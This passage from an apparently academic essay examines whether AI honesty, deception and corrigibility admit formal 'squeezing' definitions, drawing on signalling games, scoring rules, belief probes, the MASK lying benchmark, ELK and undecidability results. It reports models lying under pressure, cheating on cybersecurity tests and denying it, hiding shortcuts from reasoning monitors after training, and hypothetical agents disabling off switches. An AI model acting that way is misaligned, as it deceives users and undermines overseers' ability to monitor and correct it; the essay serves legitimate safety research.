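Now suppose the signaller is weak. The target spares it, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. The target would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

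The test for intention compares bluffing with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Bluffing earns the signaller 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, and honesty earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were certain to spare a weak signaller, honesty would earn 3, and the signaller would have no reason to bluff. The signaller therefore intends the target's decision. Since it doesn't believe that it is strong, it meets all three conditions for deception.

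The third condition holds because this signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed that strength. Some later definitions require more than the absence of belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone with false information. If we judged beliefs only by behaviour in this game, a consistent bluffer would not count as deceptive under either definition.

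The target also has the correct probability that the signaller is strong. The signaller always defends, so seeing it defend leaves that probability at 0.9. The signaller has only withheld the information that a retreat would have given. So the 2023 definition covers concealment as well as lying.

### What a diagram can rule out

Ward and colleagues' path criterion is both sound and complete for intention. Its soundness carries over to deception, because fixing the target's policy leaves a game with a single decision, where their soundness theorem applies. A signaller can intend the target's decision, which deception requires, only if a path leads from the signaller's decision through the target's decision to the signaller's utility.

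Completeness doesn't carry over, because the path is necessary for deceiving someone but not sufficient. Suppose we add an arrow to the war game so that the target observes the signaller's type. The path is still there, but the target can no longer be wrong about the type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that the 2023 definition doesn't allow false beliefs about what an agent directly observes.

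In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception. The first was to train the signaller as though its decision could not affect the target's, which cuts the path between the two decisions. The second, called shielding, started from a policy known to be safe and replaced it only with better policies that passed a deception check. The check covers every possible setting of the game, so it is sound and complete for the formal definition.

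In the war game, an ordinary signaller learned to bluff, while both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to the target, who bets on the number. One time in ten, the signaller earns more if the target bets on the wrong number. When the path was cut, the signaller couldn't earn anything and the target had no information, so neither learned anything. Shielding produced a signaller that always reported the right number.

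Cutting the path therefore prevents teaching and persuasion as well as deception. Shielding is more selective, but checking every setting is practical only in very small games. The experiments also had only one round and kept the target's policy fixed.

### Intending a decision or intending a belief

The 2023 conditions require S to intend T's decision, but not to intend T's false belief. Suppose a travel assistant correctly recommends the cheapest train because it wants the traveller to take that train. The traveller wrongly believes that it will rain, and would otherwise have walked. The assistant knows nothing about the weather. It intends the traveller's decision, the traveller has a false belief about the rain, and the assistant doesn't share that belief. The definition, read literally, therefore counts the assistant as a deceiver, even though it never mentioned the weather.

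The same feature matters for the distinction that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw between tactical and conditioned deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In tactical deception, an agent acts because of the effect on someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog has learned only that whining gets the door opened, its deception is conditioned. It meets the 2023 conditions in either case. One could test which kind it is by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

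Smith and colleagues want to detect tactical deception in AI systems, but they argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. In one example, a model learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The training data rewarded favouring some nationalities, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or just have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

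Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. A researcher who looked only at the transcript might call this deception, but nothing in the machine selects concealment for the effect it would have.

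This is a good objection to labelling transcripts, but it doesn't refute the 2023 definition. If the user were certain to be misled anyway, the coins would land the same way, so the machine doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### Two conditions around honesty

None of these works puts honesty between a narrow and a wide condition. As an illustration, the wide condition could be that a system never asserts what it believes to be false. The narrow condition could add that it discloses everything it knows that is relevant to the listener's question.

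Suppose a buyer asks an AI sales assistant what condition a used car is in. There are three cases:

- **A sincere mistake.** The assistant has an inspection report that wrongly lists the brakes as sound. It passes on everything in the report and says that the brakes are sound.
- **A misleading truth.** The assistant knows that the brakes have failed a test. It replies that a mechanic fitted new brake pads in March, which is true, so that the buyer will assume the brakes work.
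- **Silence.** The assistant knows that the brakes have failed a test. It describes the engine and tyres accurately and doesn't mention the brakes.

| Case | Meets the wide condition | Meets the narrow condition | Deceptive on the 2023 definition, if the buyer is misled and buys the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Silence | Yes | No | Only if the assistant kept quiet to get the sale |

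A sincere mistake meets both conditions, and researchers broadly agree that it is honest. The labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude ordinary errors from deception. Friedl and colleagues even count a paranoid football referee as honest. He wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report and makes the wrong call, but he believes the call is right.

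The misleading truth falls between the conditions. The assistant chose that sentence because it expected the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion, though one could say in its defence that it asserted nothing false and the buyer was free to ask more. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which rules out actively deceiving people as well as lying to them. This kind of deception is also easy to produce. Starace and colleagues describe a game character built to steer players away from their goals. It used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of its deception, so checking its statements for falsehoods would miss nearly all of it.

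People disagree more about silence. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts deliberately leaving out key information as a lie by omission, and *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* counts deliberate concealment as deception. But Anthropic's guidance allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself, and to decline to share information about itself, without being dishonest. Many people also have duties of confidentiality. Few people would call an estate agent dishonest for openly declining to tell the seller how much the buyer could pay, even though that information is relevant.

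The gap therefore contains behaviour that most people would call dishonest, such as the remark about the brake pads, and behaviour that most would call honest, such as the estate agent's refusal. No closing theorem can connect the two conditions unless the wide one is changed to exclude the first kind and the narrow one to admit the second. Using "does not deceive anyone", in the 2023 sense, for both conditions would close the gap, but only by stipulation, and it would count the travel assistant as dishonest.

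Even the narrow condition may not be enough. The assistant could disclose the brake failure on page 300 of a 400-page document, expecting the buyer not to read that far. To exclude this, the condition would have to require that the listener can find and understand what matters, which depends on the listener as well as the system.

### Truth is a poor test of honesty

Nayebi's truthfulness utility scores each sentence by whether it is true, not by whether the assistant believes it. A score of 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. The sincere mistake about the brakes is honest but scores −1, the same as a lie. The remark about the new brake pads scores 1 even though it is misleading. The silent assistant also scores 1, because everything it says about the engine and tyres is true.

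Nayebi introduces the utility to stop the assistant from influencing people with falsehoods, and it does discourage those. But it can also discourage honest answers. The assistant may send an empty message, which presumably scores 1 because it contains no false sentence. An answer the assistant is 90% sure of scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. On truthfulness alone, the assistant therefore scores higher by saying nothing than by sharing its best guess.

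Friedl and colleagues point out that rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. If officials check a referee's calls afterwards and reward the correct ones, the referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right. But a referee has to make a call, and the argument fails for an agent that can earn the full reward by saying nothing.

### Does intention depend on how the agent works?

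Whether the silent assistant is deceptive depends on why it kept quiet. Researchers want to settle this without assuming that it has human-like aims or any particular internal design.

A definition of deception could leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects: the system's signals lead someone to a false belief, and the person then acts in a way that benefits the system. This is useful for studying harm, but it counts the sincere mistake about the brakes as deception if the mistake wins a sale. The definition also refers to the system's objectives, so someone still has to work out what those are.

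Starace and colleagues instead assess intention at the level of design, asking whether an algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause an outcome. This test works for their game character, which they built to mislead. It is less useful for deception that nobody designed, which they describe as already present in several families of models.

Ward and colleagues offer two definitions. The subjective one is the inequality above, applied to the agent's own causal model of the world and utilities. The behavioural one depends only on whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed. They prove that the two coincide if the agent chooses an optimal policy however its environment changes, and prefers that policy to an alternative only when it yields strictly more utility.

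Without those assumptions, a system can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose the signaller in the war game bluffs to avoid an attack, but is so used to defending that it would keep doing so even if the target could no longer attack. It intends to prevent the attack under the subjective definition, but not under the behavioural one. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition fits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent.

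In 2024 the behavioural definition was tested on GPT-4, then a leading language model. GPT-4 was told to get a user to say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed, but whether it did depends on why it refused. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user. Or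 it may have recognised the instructions all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

Shkolnikov proposes examining the scores a language model gives to possible replies before it picks one. A model that has traded on inside information protects its gains by denying it, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely admitting that it did. If a model favours the false reply only when it benefits, that is evidence that the advantage matters to the model. Comparing scores avoids mistaking an unlucky random choice for a preference, but it requires access to the scores and applies only to systems that use them to produce text.

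The behavioural definition doesn't need this access, but it assumes that guaranteeing an outcome changes nothing else that matters to the agent. With a language model, the guarantee is usually another sentence in the prompt, which can also change how the model interprets the request. To rule that out for the C-4 test, researchers would have to know how GPT-4 represented the request, and the behavioural definition was supposed to make that unnecessary.

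## Honesty as reporting what one believes

A system can also be called honest if its reports match its beliefs, whatever its intentions. This is weaker than requiring it not to deceive, since the assistant that truthfully mentioned the new brake pads would count as honest. But we can apply this definition without working out what the system was trying to achieve, and when the reports are probabilities, there is a theorem that looks like a closing theorem.

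### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow, and we want to give her a reason to say so. A scoring rule sets a reward or penalty for each possible report and outcome. It is proper if no report gives her a better expected score than her real probability does, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one.

The Brier score is strictly proper. It counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the report and the outcome. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, three possible reports compare as follows:

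| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Reporting x has an expected loss of 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², which is lowest when x is 0.7. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, reporting 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

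Many other rules are strictly proper, and a theorem describes all of them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. In the version in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), a rule with finite scores is proper if and only if it derives from a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. The rule is strictly proper if and only if the function is strictly convex, meaning its graph also has no straight stretches.

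*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the link with a picture. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p expects to receive G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve. The tangent to this curve at x gives the payments for a report of x. Its height at p = 1 is the payment if it rains, and its height at p = 0 is the payment if it doesn't.

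The height at 0.7 of the tangent drawn at x is what our forecaster expects to receive for reporting x. Each tangent lies below the curve except where they touch, because the curve is strictly convex. The highest tangent at 0.7 is therefore the one drawn at 0.7, with a height of 0.79. The tangents drawn at 0.6 and 1 have heights of 0.78 and 0.70 there, which match the losses in the table.

Conversely, every proper rule derives from a convex function. For a fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line as the belief varies. Because the rule is proper, an honest forecaster's expected payment at each belief is the height of the highest line. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so the honest forecaster's expected payment is the convex function from which the rule derives.

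### Honest rewards and honest systems

We can set out this theorem as a squeezing argument about payment schemes. The informal notion is that a scheme always gives the forecaster a reason to report her real probability rather than any other. The narrow condition is that the scheme derives from a strictly convex function. The wide condition is that, whatever the forecaster believes, the honest report does better than any other. The penalty equal to the gap fails the wide condition, with a belief of 0.7 as the countermodel.

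The squeeze works only for a forecaster who maximises her expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that if an agent dislikes uncertain payments, one has to adjust the payments for this dislike before applying the theorem. For example, an agent whose utility from a payment s is −e⁻ˢ, and who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, does best under ordinary Brier payments by reporting about 0.64. Compared with reporting 0.7, this lowers its payment from 0.91 to 0.87 if it rains but raises it from 0.51 to 0.59 if it doesn't.

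A forecaster may also care about something besides the score. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises her expected loss by only 0.04, so an umbrella seller could easily pay her enough to outweigh it.

The larger limitation is that the theorem identifies which rewards make honesty the best policy for a certain kind of agent, but doesn't show whether a particular system is honest. A scrupulous forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 will report 0.7 even under a rule that rewards exaggeration, and an unscrupulous one with the same belief will report 0.7 under the Brier score because that gives the best expected score. The result is also limited to questions that someone can check, since applying the rule requires finding out whether it rained.

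It is also unclear how to pay a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Developers can use a scoring rule in training instead, and they already do, because the usual training objective for predicting text is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. But this score rewards a model for giving the right probabilities to the next word in a text. If the text comes from a forum of people who think the Earth is flat, the most probable continuation may be a false sentence.

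### What counts as a model's belief

To check whether a model's reports match its beliefs, we need a way to find out what it believes. Decision theorists can work out a person's beliefs from her choices, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this will work for language models, whose behaviour is more limited and which may not have preferences. But researchers can see everything that happens inside a model. They often use a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and outputs whether the model treats the sentence as true.

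Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the model works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
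- Use: the model relies on what the probe has found when it decides what to write.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe measures what a model believes. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on simple factual sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe may be detecting a property that merely coincides with truth in its training sentences, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence doesn't rule this out either, because a probe that detects whether most Westerners believe a sentence can also give fairly consistent answers.

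Evidence on uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern that separates true from false sentences about cities can differ between positive and negated sentences.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. The test is harder for more complicated behaviour, because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker.

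Each of these standards is a matter of degree, which makes belief more like feasible computation than effective computability. There could therefore be a gradual series of models from clear believers to clear non-believers. If honesty means reporting what one believes, it has the same borderline cases.

Some of the standards also aren't necessary for belief in the ordinary sense. A model trained entirely on a consistent set of falsehoods would seem to have false beliefs, but it would fail the accuracy standard. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones might be philosophically better, but they choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. *Are language models rational?* (2024) ties belief to truth more loosely, treating truth as the standard for a correct belief. On that view, a false belief is defective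 but still a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein choose a notion of belief partly for its usefulness, so their proposal is an explication in Carnap's sense. They leave open whether language models meet the standards. If a model has no beliefs, it can't be honest or dishonest in the sense of this section, however accurate it is.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark uses only a model's outputs. It treats the answer a model gives consistently without pressure as the model's belief, and checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure.

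Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 test cases, keeping 500 of them private so that developers couldn't train on them. Each case concerns a factual claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, three times in all. If the question is yes-or-no, two more questions approach it indirectly. A second language model identifies the answer given in each reply, and a program compares these answers with each other to score honesty, without using the correct answer.

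Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. None of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model lied, evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

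These figures don't show how often models lie in ordinary use. The prompts are meant to induce lying, and Scale Labs, which publishes the official rankings, says people wrote them while trying to catch out a particular list of models. The labels are also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

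Never contradicting one's unpressured answer could, with some care, serve as a wide condition in a squeezing argument. An honest model may change its answer if the prompt contains new evidence, so Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might change a model's beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of the six kinds of case has no neutral questions, because the prompt itself gives the model the relevant facts, so this kind needs separate treatment.

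The condition isn't narrow. A model that evades every question never contradicts itself, and Ren and colleagues accept that it would count as never lying. The benchmark also doesn't cover omissions, and it assumes from the situation that the model intends to mislead, without testing for that intention. Most seriously, a model could tell the same lie whether or not it was under pressure. If a model always says that a car's brakes are sound, the benchmark treats this as the model's belief, even if the model's internal activity shows that it represents the brakes as faulty.

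More recent tests check whether models admit to breaking rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, in some cases by looking up answers online or trying to get around network restrictions. When the institute asked them about the cheating, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

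This is not necessarily dishonesty, because a model that doesn't regard looking up an answer as cheating may sincerely deny having cheated. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. The clearest evidence of a mismatch between belief and report would be a model concluding in its written reasoning that an action is cheating, taking it, and later denying that it cheated. In some of the institute's cases, models considered in writing whether an action was cheating and then cheated anyway, but often the written reasoning didn't mention the question.

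### Questions that people cannot check

MASK uses facts that people can look up. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a harder case, in which a model knows something that its questioners cannot check.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

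Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the simple cases people get the answer right, so the two reporters always give the same answer. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people make even one mistake in labelling the training cases, the human simulator does better in training, because it copies the mistake.

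A proper scoring rule doesn't help if it scores reports against people's judgments instead of the facts. Suppose the predictor's state implies a 1% chance that the diamond is there and a 90% chance that a person watching the video will say that it is. If we apply the Brier score to the person's verdict, reporting 0.01 has an expected loss of about 0.88, while reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. The rule still rewards reporting an honest probability, but of the person saying the diamond is there rather than of it being there.

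A squeezing argument for honesty still lacks a strict enough wide condition. It is reasonable to require that an honest reporter answer correctly whenever the predictor and the people both understand what is going on, but the human simulator also meets this requirement. Researchers have not agreed on a further requirement that every honest reporter meets and the human simulator does not.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one attempt, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from the video. The human simulator gives the same answer about any two situations that look the same on video, whereas an honest reporter's answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter can also earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video, so that its answers vary but are unrelated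 to what the predictor knows.

A narrow condition is also hard to state. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator for a simplified case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the human's has one for where the diamond is. A simple rule can fill in the human's variable by searching the points for the diamond.

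Requiring the reporter to calculate the human's variables from the predictor's doesn't rule out the human simulator, because the predicted video it uses is one of the predictor's variables. The condition also has to specify which calculations preserve meaning, which is difficult when the predictor's variables don't resemble any human concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification and regard it as crucial.

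Their method is similar to searching for countermodels. One person proposes a training strategy, and another describes a possible predictor for which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. A single consistent description defeats the strategy, however unlikely a real predictor is to work that way. But the method has no equivalent of the completeness theorem, so a strategy that nobody has defeated may only have survived the counterexamples people have thought of.

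### When training changes the evidence

People can't check every action or answer directly, so developers look for signs of what a model is doing. They can find some in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model plans to take a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem, the plan often appears there.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally weakened this evidence. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts. But the proportion of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

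Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

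A model's written reasoning isn't a report to anyone, so leaving a shortcut out of it isn't clearly dishonest. But a test of honesty could fail in the same way. A sign that is reliable for the models researchers have studied can stop being reliable once developers train a model to produce it. Google's response, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

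A narrow condition must be sufficient for honesty in every system in its domain, including systems that developers have trained to meet the condition. "Its written reasoning never mentions a shortcut" is not sufficient even for not taking shortcuts, because a system trained to meet that condition may still take them.

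## What could replace the completeness theorem, and why the brackets are hard to state

Some of the cases so far have a theorem that closes the squeeze, while others lack even two plausible conditions to squeeze between. Kreisel and Smith presented the arguments for validity and effective computability as squeezing arguments. The other rows of this table put existing results and definitions into that form, although they were not originally presented that way.

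| Informal notion | Domain | Narrow condition | Wide condition | Closing theorem | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | First-order sentences | Derivable by the rules of logic | True in all set-theoretic models | Gödel's completeness theorem | Whether classical validity is the only notion of validity |
| Effective computability | Functions on the natural numbers | Recursive | Computable by changing a limited patch of a network at each step | Every function computable this way is recursive | Whether such small steps are enough for every algorithm |
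| Feasible computation | Yes-or-no problems | None agreed | None agreed | None | How slow is too slow, and whether to allow coin tosses |
| Secure information flow through intermediaries | Deterministic machines with a policy | The unfolded machine's states have a suitable grouping | TA-security | Every TA-secure machine has such a grouping | Whether intermediaries may release what they have not seen |
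| A guarantee that an agent gains nothing by controlling X | Diagrams with one decision | No path from the decision through X to a utility | No model has an instrumental control incentive on X | Every diagram with such a path has a model with the incentive | What a particular agent will do |
| Corrigibility about shutdown | Eight chatbot policies | Shutdown instructable, with Nayebi's wording of vigilance | Obeys and does not manipulate | A check of all eight policies | What counts as manipulation outside the example |
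| Corrigibility as a matter of preferences | Agents with preferences | Neutral, loses something by resisting, never picks a less-liked option | Has no preference about shutdown, or breaks one of Thornley's assumptions | None possible for these conditions | Whether corrigible agents share any pattern of preferences |
| Not deceiving anyone | Systems with beliefs | Asserts nothing it disbelieves and discloses everything relevant | Asserts nothing it disbelieves | None possible for these conditions | Misleading truths and justified silence |
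| Rewarding honest probabilities | Payment schemes | Derives from a strictly convex function | The honest report always has the best expected payment | McCarthy and Savage's theorem | Whether forecasters care only about expected payment |
| Reporting what one believes | Reporters that read a predictor's state | None stated precisely | Answers correctly whenever people and the predictor both understand the situation | None | How to exclude the human simulator |

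Every closing theorem in the rows about AI concerns something simpler than an AI system: a diagram, a payment scheme or a chatbot with eight possible policies.

### Candidates for a closing theorem

Gödel's completeness theorem covers every model of a sentence, and the path criterion covers every model of a diagram. Theorems like these suit questions about what a description guarantees. One could take a description of an AI system, such as its architecture and training objective, and ask whether it alone guarantees that the system is corrigible. Completing the squeeze would then require proving that every description either allows a proof of corrigibility or fits some system that isn't corrigible.

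People can recognise such a system as a countermodel only if they already agree on when a single system fails to be corrigible. Logicians agreed on when a sentence is false in a structure, and Everitt and colleagues had a definition of an incentive within one model. Without a similar agreement about corrigibility, this kind of theorem would presuppose what the squeeze is supposed to provide. Most descriptions would also guarantee very little. For example, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same training data, so a description that mentions only the data can't guarantee an honest reporter.

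A representation theorem shows that anything that behaves in a certain way acts as if it had a certain structure. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is an example from statistics. Suppose someone has finitely many options, can choose among them at random, and doesn't know which of finitely many situations they are in. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. A policy is then undominated exactly when it has the highest expected payoff under some assignment of positive probabilities to all the situations.

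For example, option A pays 10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, option B pays the reverse, and option C pays 4 either way. Neither A nor B dominates C, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it pays 5 on average whether or not it rains. No probability of rain makes C the best choice, since A or B always has an expected payoff of at least 5. If C paid 6, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice when the chance of rain is one half.

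An alignment version of the completeness theorem would show that every corrigible policy maximises a utility function of some approved kind. The restriction to an approved kind matters because any policy maximises a utility function that rewards following that policy. Nayebi's five weighted utilities are too restrictive, since they penalise the gardening robot for watering plants when it has standing permission to do so. Hudson's theorem matches two conditions exactly, but both conditions allow an agent that smashes its shutdown button.

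For secure information flow, the theorem that closes the squeeze is that every secure machine has a grouping of states that proves it secure. This looks like the best model for the behavioural parts of corrigibility, because "it stops when told to" has clear counterexamples in histories where someone tells the system to stop and it carries on. One could therefore look for a proof method that works for every system without such a history.

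But the machines in the security research were small enough for a program to group their states. If a language model reads up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible inputs has about 500,000 digits. A proof would have to use some structure in the model to handle most of them together. It would also have to avoid the suspicion that arose with TA-security, that somebody had fitted the definition to the test.

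In a small enough world, one can check every case, as with the eight chatbot policies. The result is certain for that world, but a small change to the world can break it. Adding flattery as a possible first move raises the number of policies from eight to twelve, and the squeeze fails for at least one of the new ones. Checking every case is still a good way to find mistakes in the conditions.

One can also test whether the principles people accept allow a closing theorem. Dean and Kurokawa compare squeezing with Beth's definability theorem, which applies to first-order theories. Suppose such a theory contains the accepted principles about corrigibility and the relevant mathematics. By Beth's theorem, if any two interpretations of the theory that agree about everything else must also agree about which systems are corrigible, the theory implies an explicit definition of "corrigible".

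In the chatbot example, the wide condition originally required only obedience, which left two chatbots undecided. There were four interpretations, since one could count both as corrigible, neither, only the first, or only the second. No mathematical proof could choose among them, because the mathematics was the same under all four. Choosing required the further principle that corrigibility excludes manipulation.

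### What a checkable condition can capture

Kreisel's narrow condition is useful largely because anyone can check a derivation. A program can therefore list all the valid sentences by generating every derivation in turn and printing its last line. A set that a program can list in this way is called computably enumerable. The program may never confirm that something is absent from the set.

Suppose an alignment property had a squeezing argument whose narrow condition was the existence of a machine-checkable proof. The systems with the property would be exactly those with a proof, so a program could list them. If no program can list them, no such argument exists. This rules out such an argument for second-order validity and for TO-security, which lets intermediaries pass on only what they have observed.

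Corrigibility is in the same position if the domain includes every possible program. Nayebi considers an agent that somebody has hacked, so its overseers can't assume anything about its code. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if P ever stops. A method for determining whether any agent in any environment will ever violate corrigibility could therefore determine whether P ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

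Nayebi's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it ever violates corrigibility. A program can list the agents that do, by simulating every agent for longer and longer and recording each violation. If another program could list all the agents that never do, running the two side by side would decide every case, which the theorem rules out. So no such program exists, and every sound proof system lacks a proof for some of the agents that never violate corrigibility.

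For example, an agent might search for a contradiction in standard set theory and disable its off switch if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the agent never interferes with the switch, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that set theory can't prove this. The agent therefore meets the wide condition "never interferes with its switch" without meeting the narrow condition "set theory proves that it never will".

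An agent that stands ready to disable its switch seems not to be corrigible, even if the occasion never arises, because corrigibility is a disposition. If so, the wide condition was too weak. A condition on the agent's code might be stricter and easier to check. For instance, a program can easily check that the code contains no instruction for operating the switch, though this condition would also exclude an agent that repairs the switch.

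Nayebi also considers overseers with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program halts. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by how many alternating "there is a number" and "for every number" clauses are needed to state them. "The agent violates corrigibility at some step" needs one "there is", and "the agent complies at every step" needs one "for every". Eastaugh describes Emil Post's theorem that the computable sets are exactly those that can be defined both with one "there is" and with one "for every".

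Nayebi proves that overseers can't decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility if the agents can consult the same oracle as the overseers. A stronger oracle also makes the agents harder to predict, so the problem has no fixed level in the hierarchy. But if the agents are ordinary programs with no oracle, the problem stays at the first level, and an overseer with a halting oracle could solve it. Nobody has a halting oracle, so the distinction makes little practical difference.

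The corollary that states this result also mislabels the "for every" form as describing agents that violate corrigibility. The proof in Nayebi's appendix correctly derives that form for agents that never violate it. The mistake doesn't affect the proof that the problem is undecidable.

These theorems rule out a method that gives the right verdict on every agent, but not a proof that a particular agent is safe, or a squeezing argument for corrigibility in a smaller domain, such as agents written in a restricted programming language. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions. That is surely true of hackers, but a developer who wanted a guarantee might accept some.

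Real computers also have finite memory. One can find out whether a program on such a machine ever stops by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But the number of possible states for a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2,467 digits, so this is rarely practical.

### Limiting the time

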